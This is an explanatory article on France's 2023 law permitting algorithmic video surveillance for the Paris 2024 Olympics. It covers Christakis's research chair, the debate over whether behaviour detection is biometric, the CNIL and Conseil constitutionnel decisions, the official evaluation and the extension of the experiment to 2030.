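# Theodore Christakis and France's algorithmic video surveillance law for the Paris 2024 Olympics

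## Christakis, his research group and the 2023 law

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses camera images automatically. In France, its purpose is to detect predefined events, such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag, in real time. Article 10 of the French Parliament's *LOI no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques* (2023) authorised it as an experiment, with the Paris 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in mind, and forbids facial recognition. French writers often call the technology "augmented" or "smart" cameras. The Comité d'évaluation, the official committee that evaluated the experiment, kept the statutory term "algorithmic processing" in its *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) because "augmented" could suggest progress.

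Theodore Christakis is a law professor in Grenoble who works on facial recognition. His research group published an analysis of the bill in January 2023, while Parliament was debating it. Two of his colleagues signed the analysis, but Christakis did not.

### Christakis and the AI-Regulation chair

Christakis is Professor of International, European and Digital Law at Université Grenoble Alpes. The group's page, *What is AI-Regulation?*, lists him as director of the Chair on the Legal and Regulatory Implications of Artificial Intelligence, a research programme that publishes on AI-Regulation.com and is part of MIAI, Grenoble's multidisciplinary institute for artificial intelligence. Karine Bannelier, an international lawyer, is deputy director, and Claude Castelluccia, a privacy researcher at the French computer science institute Inria, is scientific director. Christakis also co-chairs a newer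 MIAI programme, "Responsible AI: Design, Regulation and Conformity", with the Inria researcher Héber Arcolezi. The MIAI Cluster describes it as a joint effort of computer scientists and lawyers.

His other positions mostly involve cross-border data and advising governments. According to his staff profile at the Future of Privacy Forum, he directs the university's Centre for International Security and European Law and leads European research at the Cross-Border Data Forum. A biography from the CCNE, France's national ethics committee, lists him as a member of the French National Digital Council, the national pilot committee on digital ethics and a British government expert council on international data transfers.

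Christakis's closest work to the Olympics law is *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe*, a series of reports he wrote with Bannelier, Castelluccia and Le Métayer. Part 2 classifies the uses of facial recognition, and Part 3 deals with its use to authorise access, for instance at a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in a passport. The chair published the reports in May 2022, before the government presented its Olympics bill, so they do not show what he and his co-authors thought of it. Christakis has not commented on the Olympics law in any known article, interview, hearing or post.

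### The chair's article on the bill

On 27 January 2023, the group published its analysis of the bill, *AI-Assisted Security at the Paris 2024 Olympic Games* (Lodie and Celis Juarez, 2023). The paper takes its definition of facial recognition from a 2019 paper by the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and its distinction between identification and verification (checking that a person is who they say they are) from the 2022 reports. It starts from the government's decision to drop facial recognition for the Games, both for identifying people in a crowd and for checking staff and athletes at the gates, and examines whether the technology that replaced it is less invasive.

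Lodie and Celis Juarez argue that algorithmic video surveillance still carries risks, and more of them than ordinary video surveillance does. Software that does not process biometric data can process other personal data. A camera near a clinic or a place of worship can reveal something sensitive about everyone who walks in. Passers-by cannot see the software, and it runs on cameras that cities already own, so it can spread quickly and cheaply. They say a system that leads to a decision about one person poses a different risk from one that counts people for statistics.

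They also called the bill's drafting "deliberately vague" because it let the software look for "predetermined events" but left the list of events to a later decree. They expected the parliamentary debates to make things clearer, but the government did not name the events until its decree, seven months later. This resolved only part of the complaint. De la Bruyère, a doctoral researcher at Aix-Marseille, points out in his study *La sécurité des Jeux* that the decree never specifies which "circumstances" make an event risky enough. He argues that any event that draws a large enough crowd can put people's safety at risk, which leaves the authorities wide discretion.

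Lodie and Celis Juarez's last criticism is that AI systems are often sold as a "silver bullet" for big events, yet few people had assessed whether they work. Their own evidence was thin. Their main French example is a trial in Toulouse, which a deputy mayor described in a 2019 newspaper article as not "totally satisfactory". That is enough to show how little anyone knew in January 2023, but not that the cameras fail. Two years later, the Comité d'évaluation provided better evidence when it found that performance varied greatly with the operator and the type of event.

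According to a disclaimer at the end of the article, its statements are "attributable only to the author" and not necessarily the view of other members of the chair. So it would be wrong to read the article as Christakis's opinion, even though he directs the group that published it.

### From bill to law

Before the 2023 bill, cities such as Nice and Marseille had already acquired video analysis software, and the rail operator SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP had run their own programmes, all with an uncertain legal basis. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the government first drafted a provision, also without facial recognition, for an earlier bill on criminal responsibility and internal security. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, gave its opinion on that plan in October 2021. At the Champions League final at the Stade de France on 28 May 2022,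 supporters without tickets got in while others with valid tickets could not. Within two weeks, the government's delegate for major sporting events had recommended a legal framework for algorithms that count people and detect crowd movements.

The government introduced the Olympics bill in December 2022, with the camera provisions in Article 7. Senators approved it in January 2023, as Villanova University's *Privacy in Paris* recounts, and the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, took up the article in March. Opponents and defenders argued mainly about what the experiment would lead to. Laanstra-Corn and Sewell (2024) report in *Algorithmic Surveillance Takes the Stage at the Paris Olympics* that 38 civil society organisations asked deputies to reject the article as a step towards normalising exceptional surveillance. Sacha Houlié, who chaired the Assembly's law committee, responded by citing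 the 2016 attack in Nice, when a truck drove into the crowd on the Promenade des Anglais. He said algorithmic processing would have recognised the abnormal behaviour and prevented the attack. It is plausible that the software would have detected the truck, since it looks for vehicles in prohibited areas, but preventing the attack would also have required police who could stop the truck within seconds of an alert.

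Parliament changed the experiment's end date. The government's bill would have let it run until 30 June 2025. The committee text that deputies debated, reproduced in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023), ended it on 31 December 2024. The enacted law set the end date at 31 March 2025, almost seven months after the Paralympics closed. Supporters of the longer period argued that deciding whether to keep the system required enough time for testing. De la Bruyère argues instead that if the experiment needed that long, and covered concerts and festivals as well as sport, the Games were a pretext. The dates alone cannot settle which reading is right, but they show that Parliament never meant to confine the software to the Games.

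The remaining steps went quickly because the government had chosen the accelerated procedure. Deputies passed an amended version on 28 March 2023, the date on the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023). The Assembly held its final vote on 11 April and the Senate on 12 April, according to an outside submission in the Conseil constitutionnel's *2023-850 DC* (2023) file. On 17 April, more than sixty deputies referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. Its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the camera provision with one reservation, and the President signed the law two days later.

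Article 7 of the bill became Article 10 of the law, as La Quadrature du Net (2023), a French digital rights group that opposed the measure, notes in its submission to the Conseil. The enacted law's Article 7, which the Conseil struck down, was a different provision in the chapter on doping.

### How Article 10 works

The French Parliament allowed the software only to secure sporting, recreational or cultural events whose attendance or circumstances put them at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software may use images from public surveillance cameras that already have a permit or from cameras on drones. The cameras may cover the venue and its surroundings, public transport vehicles and stations, and the roads that serve them.

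The software may do one thing with those images, which is to detect predetermined events in real time and flag them. It may not identify anyone biometrically, process biometric data, use facial recognition or link its results automatically to other personal data files. The government fixed the list of events in Article 3 of its decree of 28 August 2023:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
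- a person or vehicle moving against the common direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle entering or standing in a prohibited or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too high a density of people
- the start of a fire

The list also excludes some uses. The Comité d'évaluation explains that the software may flag an abandoned bag, but that nobody may use it to trace the bag's owner.

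Before a deployment, technicians calibrate the software for each camera under the supervision of an interior ministry official. They draw the zone in the picture that the software should watch and set thresholds, such as the maximum number of people per square metre. The software runs on a server that receives the video. When it detects one of the listed events, it sends the control room an alert with the camera, time and type of event. It does not mark the part of the picture that triggered the alert, so the operator has to find the cause.

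Alerts may go only to individually authorised and trained staff of the national police, the gendarmerie, the fire and rescue services, municipal police forces and the security services of SNCF and RATP. These staff confirm or dismiss each alert and, according to the CNIL's public guidance, decide whether to call in the relevant services. The law prohibits any individual decision or prosecution based solely on the software's output.

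How well that safeguard works depends on how operators behave in front of a screen. In June 2024 France's national human rights commission warned that automation bias, the tendency to follow whatever a program recommends, could lead operators to carry out its recommendations instead of checking them. Having to search the picture for the cause of an alert counters this bias a little, but it takes time. Operators are still under pressure, since SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to monitor them.

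A service that wants to use the software must apply to the prefect, the state's representative in each department, or in Paris to the prefect of police. The prefect may agree only if the use is proportionate to its purpose, and must publish a decision with reasons, naming the event, the area covered and the service in charge. An authorisation lasts at most one month. The prefect can renew it if the conditions still hold, and receives a weekly report while the software is running. The law requires that the public learn of the cameras in advance, unless circumstances prevent this or notice would defeat the purpose. Under the decree, people can ask for access to their data or for its deletion, but cannot object to the processing.

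### The suppliers

The law let the state build the software, commission it or buy it. With the Games only months away, the interior ministry bought it through a national tender launched in August 2023 and awarded that December. The tender narrowed the experiment further. The ministry dropped drones because it judged the available products immature, although the CNIL's public guidance still mentioned them, and it excluded software that keeps learning while in use. Bidders had to be able to detect intrusions, crowd movements and abnormal density. Detecting abandoned objects, weapons, people on the ground and fires was optional, so a product could win without detecting everything listed in the decree.

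The Comité d'évaluation names three first-choice suppliers. Wintics won the lots for the Paris region and for public transport, Videtics the lot that included the south-east, and ChapsVision the rest of the country. Laanstra-Corn and Sewell add a fourth company, Orange Business, and put the maximum value of the contracts at 8 million euros. The ministry had barred any company from taking first place in more than one regional lot, hoping to compare several products. But Cannes was the only municipality to take part, and every other deployment was in the Paris region. The experiment therefore mostly tested Wintics's software, which the Paris police, SNCF and RATP all used. Cannes used Videtics's software, and nobody used ChapsVision's.

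Operators first used the software live in April 2024, around a Black Eyed Peas concert. By the end of that year they had run it at 33 events, on up to about 800 cameras. By 6 January 2025 the ministry had committed about 886,000 euros, far below the spending ceiling.

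## Why the law excludes facial recognition, and whether behaviour detection is biometric

Article 10 bars the suppliers' software from recognising faces or processing any biometric data. The government had considered two uses of facial recognition for the Games and dropped both. Critics replied that the software the government chose instead is also biometric, and that the ban therefore contradicts the power the same article grants. Whether they are right depends on what "biometric" means in data protection law.

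### What counts as facial recognition

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Ordinary video footage does not meet this definition. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considers footage biometric data only after technical processing that helps to identify an individual. In facial recognition, that processing turns the image into a template, a set of features that a computer can compare with other templates.

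Authentication, or verification, compares a face with one stored template, while identification compares it with many to find out who the person is. *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues, 2022) divides identification further by how many people the cameras capture, and adds face analysis, which involves no comparison. In its notation, N stands for everyone present in a place and M for the people in a database.

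| Use | Faces captured | Reference faces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 1 | 1 | Automated passport gates at French borders |
| Face search | 1 | M | Police compare a suspect's photo with TAJ, a French criminal investigation database |
| Large-scale matching | N | M | London police scan a street for people on a watchlist |
| Targeted tracking | N | 1 or M | A trial proposed for the Nice Carnival |
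| Face analysis | 1 or N | None | Software checks whether people in a station are wearing masks |

The authors separate these uses because the risks differ even when the technique is the same. Police who look up one suspect's photo and police who scan thousands of people crossing a road both rely on identification, but only the scan makes a template of every passer-by. They add that deleting the templates of people who do not match does not reduce the scale of the scan. Different techniques can also serve the same purpose. A stadium can admit staff by comparing each face with the photo linked to a badge, or by searching a database of everyone with a pass. The authors hoped their table would make public debate more precise, and quote the CNIL's 2019 complaint that the debate was "sometimes distorted by a poor grasp of this technology".

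The classification by Christakis and his co-authors covers only faces and leaves out recognition of gait or behaviour that does not rely on the face. Their work therefore shows what France gave up in 2022, but neither side can cite it on whether the replacement, behaviour detection, is biometric.

### How the government dropped both uses

The government ruled out using facial recognition for identification before the events that prompted the strongest calls for it. *AI-Assisted Security at the Paris 2024 Olympic Games*, a 2023 article by Lodie and Celis Juarez, reports that Cédric O, the digital affairs secretary, addressed the question before senators on 16 March 2022. He told them that the government would already have had to decide to use identification at the Games, and that it had chosen not to, "given the political context and the sensitivity of the subject". He saw no reason to give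 up authentication, for instance to check certain staff at the entrances to Olympic venues. A senior interior ministry official also spoke only of access control for staff or athletes.

Some senators wanted to keep identification available. In a report of 10 May 2022, Marc-Philippe Daubresse, Arnaud de Belenet and Jérôme Durain called for a ban on biometric surveillance at public events and places of worship, but were willing to consider exceptions for events at particular risk, such as the Olympics. They would have allowed authentication with people's consent, and were prepared to make it compulsory, as an experiment, in areas that needed exceptional security.

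After the disorder at the Champions League final at the Stade de France on 28 May 2022, Christian Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, argued for using facial recognition at major events. His city had tested it at its 2019 carnival. The final was a weak argument for facial recognition, because matching faces against a watchlist does not show who holds a valid ticket. Comparing each supporter's face with a photo linked to the ticket could have helped, but the organisers would have needed a photo of every spectator.

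In October 2022 Senator Claude Kern asked the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, whether France would follow Japan, which had used facial recognition for authentication at the Tokyo Games. Darmanin said he was not in favour, calling the technology "a societal choice" that carried some risk because France could not guarantee that a different regime would not use it against citizens. On 23 November *Le Parisien* reported that the government had dropped its plan to use facial recognition, and the bill presented the next month did not provide for it even at staff entrances. An amendment by a right-wing member of parliament to bring it back failed.

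Darmanin's reason explains why the law excludes identification better than it explains why the law excludes authentication. A system that can find anyone in a crowd would be much more useful to an authoritarian government than a gate that checks accredited staff. His reason also counts to some extent against the software the government kept. La Quadrature du Net and four allied organisations pointed out in their submission to the Conseil constitutionnel that algorithms trained on sports crowds could later be used to monitor demonstrations.

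The CNIL, which says it asked for the exclusion, gives other reasons. Facial recognition could bring unprecedented surveillance and end anonymity in public, it relies on a feature that people keep for life, and its error rates can vary with gender or skin colour. Better software could reduce the errors but would worsen the loss of anonymity.

The political argument continued after the exclusion. Less than a month after the President signed the law, senators voted for an experiment with facial recognition, as the Paris lawyers Carbon de Seze and Alexandre Minot-Chartier noted in Revue Politique.

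### The bans in Article 10

In *Big Brother is Watching the Olympic Games* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Sophie Duroy translates the bill's three bans. The processing may not "use any biometric identification system", "process any biometric data" or "implement any facial ...".

The law's broadest ban is on biometric data. It covers gait and body shape as well as faces, and it rules out both authentication and identification because each needs a template. Face analysis without a template is harder to classify, since Christakis and his co-authors do not count it as facial recognition in the strict sense. Even so, the software may not detect emotions or masks, because neither is on the list of predetermined events.

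Without the further ban on automatic links, a supplier could connect an alert to a police file, for example, without using facial recognition. The ban applies to what the software does, so it does not stop an officer who recognises someone on the screen from consulting a file under the ordinary rules.

These bans apply only to the software that Article 10 authorises. They did not affect the passport gates or the police's use of facial recognition with TAJ, both of which have their own legal basis.

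### The critics' argument

Duroy, the five organisations that wrote to the Conseil and the 38 organisations whose open letter ARTICLE 19 (2023), a free expression group, published all argue that the software cannot work without biometric data. Their argument has four premises:

1. To detect behaviour, the software must analyse people's bodies, including their posture, gait and movements.
2. These are physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which are what biometric data describe.
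3. To flag a person, the software must isolate that person from the rest of the crowd.
4. Isolating a person in this way is unique identification, even if nobody knows the person's name.

If all four premises hold, the software processes biometric data every time it flags someone. La Quadrature du Net and its allies therefore called the law's statement that the software processes none "technically and legally false". The argument has become widespread, but its versions are not independent. Duroy takes the first two premises from the open letter, and Nteboheng Maya Mokuena relies on the same letter in *Playing Games with Rights* (*Georgetown Law Technology Review*).

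The first premise is right for most of the listed events, though not for a fire or an abandoned bag. The second is also right, but it meets only part of the definition. According to *EDPB Guidelines on "video surveillance"*, a summary by the digital security industry association Eurosmart, the EDPB considers the nature of the data, the technical processing and the purpose of uniquely identifying someone. Software that only sorts people into categories, such as "lying down" or "walking against the flow", falls outside Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of sensitive data.

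The dispute is therefore about the fourth premise. La Quadrature du Net and its allies support it with the EDPB's guidelines on video devices, under which unique identification does not require a civil identity, only the ability to tell that this is one and the same person. So a name is unnecessary, but the software does need two observations to compare, and in the simplest cases it makes no such comparison. If it draws a box around a body at 9.04 pm, it has told that body apart from its neighbours, but it has not identified anyone unless it can recognise the person at 9.10 pm or on another camera.

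The critics' case is stronger when the software has to track someone over time. To detect a person walking against the flow, it must link that person's positions over several frames. It can do this by location alone, because people hardly move between frames, or it can compute a description of each body and look for the closest match. If that description is detailed enough to recognise the person later, it may "allow" unique identification within the meaning of the definition, even if nobody intends to use it that way. Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, but Article 10 of the French law bans biometric data whatever the purpose. A supplier could therefore break the French ban by using such detailed descriptions to track people.

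Such a breach would be hard to detect. La Quadrature du Net and its allies explain that in deep learning the software determines which features of an image matter. Engineers can see whether it detects a running person correctly, but not how it does so, and they may not notice if it relies on clothing or skin colour. The organisations' conclusion that nobody can prevent the use of biometric information goes too far, because a program can respond to skin colour, and discriminate, without being able to tell one person from another. But their point does show that a supplier's assurance is not enough and that someone has to examine what the software computes and stores.

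### The reply of the government and the CNIL

The deputies who referred the law to the Conseil also argued that the ban contradicts the purpose of the software, which in their view is to recognise individuals. The government replied in its *Observations du Gouvernement sur la loi relative aux jeux olympiques et paralympiques* (10 May 2023) that there was no contradiction. It listed the events it planned to include in the decree and said that in each case the software would flag events and situations, not individuals.

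This is only partly true of the list. A crowd movement is a situation, but a person who has entered a prohibited area is an individual, and the alert is meant to draw staff's attention to that person. The government's position would have been easier to defend if it had said that the software detects that someone is there without establishing who it is. The legal definition draws this distinction, which applies even when an alert concerns an individual.

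The CNIL makes the same distinction. Lodie and Celis Juarez explain that its July 2022 position on augmented cameras dealt only with systems that do not process biometric data. Its objection to facial recognition refers to the "unique identification of individuals" through their faces. But the CNIL does not regard non-biometric systems as harmless, since they analyse people automatically, whereas older cameras only filmed them.

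The lack of biometric data does not make the people filmed anonymous. In its impact study, the government presented the exclusion of facial recognition as a guarantee of anonymity. De Seze and Minot-Chartier objected that the same study provided for people's rights to access and erase their data, which would make no sense if the data were anonymous.

### Three examples

According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the text that deputies debated placed the software under the GDPR and the French data protection law of 1978. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019) point out that police work to prevent crime and threats to public security falls under a separate EU directive. The GDPR and the directive define biometric data in the same way, so which one applies does not affect how the following examples are classified.

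When a person is lying on the ground, the software recognises the shape of the body and sends an alert. If someone could identify the person in the image, the image is personal data and data protection law applies. Posture is a physical characteristic, and the software has processed it technically, but thousands of people could produce the same result, so it does not allow anyone to identify this person. The data are therefore not biometric, and Article 10 permits the alert. The software's result does not become biometric data if an operator happens to recognise the person on the screen.

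The critics' better objection is that homeless people lie down in public more often than others. The decree reduces this problem by listing a person on the ground "following a fall", if the software can tell someone who has fallen from someone resting. The decree does not list Duroy's example of a behaviour that would single out homeless people, standing still for more than 300 seconds.

Software can follow a person across cameras by their clothing. For example, an operator selects someone in a red coat, and the software looks for the same coat on other cameras. In their 2022 report, the senators treated recognition by clothing as non-biometric and cited an SNCF project called PREVIENS. That fits the definition of biometric data, since a coat is not a characteristic of the body. But the software is used to establish that the same person appears on both cameras, which is how the EDPB understands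 unique identification. If the software also uses height, build or gait, the data can become biometric. Suppliers offer features close to this boundary. La Quadrature du Net and its allies quote a product description by the French company Evitech that includes counting appearances of the same silhouette on successive cameras.

Article 10 does not allow police to use the software to follow a person by their coat, whether or not this involves biometric data, because the software may only detect predetermined events and following a person is not one of them. Outside the experiment, police would need a separate legal basis for such a search. Tracking without biometric data can also be more intrusive than a biometric check, since following someone's coat through a city can reveal far more about them than a passport gate does.

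A camera at a station entrance films everyone who comes in. The software makes a template of each face, compares it with the templates of wanted people and reports likely matches. This is large-scale matching in the classification by Christakis and his co-authors, and the face templates meet every part of the definition of biometric data. The EDPB's guidelines on police facial recognition, summarised in Certifico's *Guidelines EDPB 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2023), classify the data as a special category, which the police directive allows authorities to process only where strictly necessary.

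The system also processes the biometric data of people who are not on the list. The EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) illustrates this with a hotel that wants to recognise its VIP guests as they arrive. The camera has to scan every guest to find the VIPs, so the hotel needs everyone's consent. Police cannot ask a whole crowd for consent, so they would need a law that authorises the scan. Article 10 forbids the scan, because a watchlist search would break all three of its bans, and an automatic comparison with a police file would also break the ban on links.

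## The CNIL, the Conseil constitutionnel and the extended experiment

The software allowed by Article 10 uses no biometric data, but it analyses everyone who walks past a camera. The CNIL and the Conseil constitutionnel each had to decide what safeguards this required, and both accepted a limited experiment. The Conseil told Parliament to take account of the results before making the measure permanent. Parliament has since extended the experiment to 2030, although the official evaluation found its results uneven.

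### The CNIL's two opinions

In July 2022, five months before the government presented the Olympics bill, the CNIL published its position on augmented cameras in public places. An ordinary camera films everyone, but operators can watch only a few screens at a time, so most passers-by attract no attention. The software in an augmented camera analyses every person in every image. The CNIL concluded that adding this software changes the nature of the surveillance and is more than a technical upgrade.

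French law already let public authorities install cameras in the street, but it did not let police connect them to software that looks for offences or suspicious behaviour. The CNIL said police would need a specific law to do this, with safeguards set by Parliament. It was less strict about software that only produces anonymous statistics, such as passenger counts.

The CNIL also pointed out that, although data protection law often lets people object to the processing of their data, passers-by cannot do so before the camera has analysed them. Many uses therefore need a legal text that sets aside the right to object, as the decree of August 2023 later did for the Olympics experiment.

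The CNIL gave its opinion on the bill on 8 December 2022, in deliberation No. 2022-118. It noted that the government had adopted the main safeguards the CNIL had recommended in July. The software would run as an experiment, limited in time and place, and only to deal with serious risks to people. It would not process biometric data, consult other files or make decisions by itself. Even so, the CNIL called the deployment a turning point that would help define the role of such technology in society. Vie publique's *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023), a page on the French government's public information site, presents the opinion as a set of reservations.

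According to Vie publique's *JO 2024 Loi du 19 mai 2023 Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2023), Parliament then added its own safeguards, requiring advance notice to the public, human control, a risk management system and training for everyone with access to the alerts. Its amendments also provided for the CNIL to support and monitor the experiment and for members of parliament to help evaluate it. The CNIL did not gain the power to refuse a deployment, which remained with the prefect.

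### The challenge to Article 10

Panot and Chatelain (2023), who respectively led the left-wing La France insoumise group and the Ecologist group in the Assemblée nationale, asked the Conseil constitutionnel to review the law. They argued that an experiment meant for Games ending in September 2024 had no reason to run until March 2025. They also objected that the law covered events unrelated to the Games and that its safeguards did not adequately protect privacy, freedom of movement and the right to demonstrate.

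The deputies' complaint about vagueness rested on a constitutional doctrine called *incompétence négative*. The constitution requires Parliament itself to set the main rules on civil liberties, so Parliament breaches it by leaving too much to the government. They said Parliament had done so here, because the law did not define the events the software would look for, the situations in which police could use it or the training operators would need.

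La Quadrature du Net and its four allies, including a lawyers' union and a magistrates' union, supported the challenge. On proportionality, they argued that because the software analyses a whole crowd to find a handful of incidents, the state had to show that it needed the software, and had not done so. The law's vagueness made proportionality harder to judge, because nobody can weigh the benefit of detecting an event against the intrusion without knowing what the event is.

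### How the Conseil decided

The Conseil constitutionnel started from a premise close to the CNIL's. It found that systematic, automated analysis can "considerably" increase the number and precision of the details police extract from camera images, even though the software does not change how the cameras collect them. It held that Parliament could authorise such analysis to prevent threats to public order, provided that it added specific safeguards for privacy.

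The Conseil found those safeguards in the law's restriction to high-risk events, which excludes events where only property is at risk, and in the prefect's duty to keep each authorisation proportionate and give reasons for it. Anyone affected can challenge the decision in the administrative courts, where an urgent-applications judge can suspend it. This remedy is useful only if people learn of the authorisation in time, and the law does not always require advance notice.

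The Conseil relied on two rules when it assessed human control of the software. No decision may be based solely on the software's output, and people must be able to check the software's criteria and data and correct any bias.

The Conseil repeated the legal definition of biometric data without settling the technical dispute over it, and held that the government must ensure the software can detect each event on its list without such data. If that proved impossible for an event, the decree listing it would be unlawful, but Article 10 would remain valid. The Conseil responded similarly to the complaint about vagueness. Parliament could leave the list to a decree because the law already defined the kind of risk the events must reveal, and the courts could check whether the government had respected that limit.

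These answers protected the law by leaving the difficult questions to the decree and its application. That is a reasonable way to review a law before anyone has used it, but de la Bruyère points out that the decree did not specify which circumstances make an event risky enough to allow the surveillance.

The Conseil also rejected the complaint about the end date, noting that Parliament had never meant the experiment only for the Games and had set a precise limit. But before making the system permanent, Parliament would have to take account of the evaluation's results and weigh the intrusion into privacy against how effectively the software prevented threats to public order. The Conseil could then review the system again. So in 2023 it had approved the safeguards without any finding that the software worked.

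The Conseil did not examine EU law either. When the deputies complained that a neighbouring article ignored the EU's draft rules on artificial intelligence, it replied that reviewing laws against international agreements was not its role in this procedure.

### What the reservation requires

The Conseil upheld Article 10 with a reservation, a condition that the authorities read the provision in a certain way. The law that Parliament passed already limited an authorisation to one month, with renewal only if the conditions still held. Accounts of the reservation differ. Some describe it as a limit on how long an authorisation can last, and Vie publique also says it concerns duration.

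The reservation, in paragraph 39 of the decision, covers cases where the conditions stop being met before the month is over. The law said that the prefect "may" then suspend or end the authorisation. The Conseil constitutionnel ruled that this provision would breach the right to privacy unless it obliged the prefect to end the authorisation immediately. For example, if an organiser cancels a festival on its second day, the prefect cannot leave the software running for the remaining weeks.

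This made the law only slightly stricter. The prefect still decides whether the risk has passed, and a delay by the prefect might go unnoticed outside the administration.

### What the evaluation found

The evaluation that the Conseil had asked Parliament to consider came in January 2025. The Comité d'évaluation, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, studied how the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and Cannes had used the software at concerts and sports matches as well as at the Games. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) cites Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches as examples of how broadly the authorities interpreted a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm.

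The software was best at detecting people who entered a prohibited area or moved against the permitted direction, especially in enclosed spaces such as metro corridors. These tasks are relatively simple because a technician can draw the zone or direction on the picture in advance. Measuring crowd density was harder. Results varied with the camera's position, and the software struggled to count people when there were too many of them, which is when a count matters most. Crowd movements were difficult to define in advance, which made it difficult to tell whether the software had detected one.

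The clearest figures are for abandoned objects. At SNCF, the software sent 270 alerts, of which 62 percent were false. It mistook things like benches and cleaning equipment for luggage. Only 21 alerts, about one in thirteen, were useful to the operators. About 80 more were neither false nor useful, presumably because the object was real but needed no response.

These numbers measure only part of the software's performance. Operators can count false positives, or alerts without a real event, by checking each alert, but to count false negatives, or real events the software misses, someone would have to review all the footage. The committee found false negatives difficult to measure, so an evening without alerts could mean either that nothing had happened or that the software had missed it. The results also depended on calibration. Raising the density threshold reduces false alerts, but a dangerous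 crowd may then go undetected. Weapons and fires are so rare that a few dozen events offer little basis for judging how well the software detects them.

Proportionality depends more on the differences between tasks than on any overall score. An alert about someone on the railway tracks can prevent a death, and the software monitors a place where hardly anyone should be. Abandoned-object detection analyses everyone who crosses a station concourse and mostly wastes the staff's time. Both uses are on the same list, but on this evidence the government had a good case for keeping the first and a weak one for keeping the second.

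The committee was more favourable on civil liberties, concluding that the experiment's design did not infringe them, according to the Sénat's summary of its own inquiry. The software could still be disproportionate, since even a small intrusion needs some benefit to justify it. Thomas Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's national human rights commission, writes that neither the committee nor the members of parliament who reviewed the Games found that the software had contributed significantly to security at the Games. He contrasts this with the attention the software had received beforehand. But the Games were a poor test of its usefulness, because so many police were present that they were likely to see many incidents without it.

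### From 2025 to 2030

Parliament's own reviews did not recommend making the system permanent. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, reviewed the experiment for the Senate's law committee. According to the Senate's summary, they concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. They saw several reasons for an extension, including the support of all four services that had used the software. Their support is relevant because they dealt with the alerts, but it is weaker evidence than a measured reduction in incidents or response times.

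The first attempt to extend the experiment failed. Members of parliament added the extension to a transport security bill, and the Conseil struck it down on 24 April 2025 (Decision 2025-878 DC). As La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains, an amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and the Conseil found none, even though SNCF and RATP had both used the software. The ruling was procedural and did not mean that a longer experiment would violate privacy. The original authorisation had already expired on 31 March.

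The government tried again to extend the experiment, through Article 35 of its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. Parliament passed the bill as Law No. 2026-201 of 20 March 2026, which moved the experiment's end date to 2027. The government had therefore used the Games to justify an extension that would end more than two years before they began. It could reasonably answer that it needed results before planning security for 2030.

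Parliament did not wait for them and in July 2026, four months later, adopted a broad law on public order known as RIPOST, an acronym of its French title, which refers to "immediate responses" to disorder. Article 50 (Article 19 in the bill) extended the experiment to 31 December 2030. Under the text published by the Sénat, police can use the software not only at venues and their surroundings but also in buildings and places open to the public that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of these buildings and places. The text also now mentions "events", without specifying what kind, alongside sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings.

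The time limits in the text Parliament adopted differ from place to place:

| Where the cameras are | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|
| Venues hosting an event, their surroundings and nearby transport | One month, renewable |
| Buildings and places at risk because of exceptional circumstances | The expected length of those circumstances, up to three months, renewable |
| Buildings and places permanently at risk | As long as the permit for the cameras |
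| Drones | As long as the permit for the drone cameras |

The rule for places permanently at risk goes further than the three-month limit, which has received the most attention. French camera permits normally last five years, so the software could run at such a place until the experiment ends. The 2023 ruling had approved authorisations tied to the length of an event, but at a station or monument that is always at risk, there is no event whose end would require the prefect to switch the software off.

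The same text requires the prefect to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions are no longer met. This puts most of the Conseil's 2023 reservation into law, although the Conseil had required the prefect to end the authorisation, not suspend it. The amendments left the ban on facial recognition and biometric data in place.

### The 2026 ruling

The Conseil constitutionnel ruled on RIPOST on 14 August 2026, in Decision 2026-915 DC. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reported that the Conseil upheld most of the law and struck down several provisions. Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) adds that the main measures were unaffected. La Quadrature du Net lists Article 50 among the measures in force, with the 2030 end date, the exposed buildings and the three-month authorisations, but does not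 mention the longer term for places permanently at risk.

The survival of Article 50 provides only limited support for the new system, because it does not establish that the Conseil considers year-round use at a building as acceptable as a month of use around a concert. When the Conseil reviews a law before promulgation, it mainly examines the provisions that members of parliament have challenged, so upholding most of a law does not amount to approving every article. A party to a court case can later challenge a provision that the Conseil has not examined.

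### More testing or a permanent system

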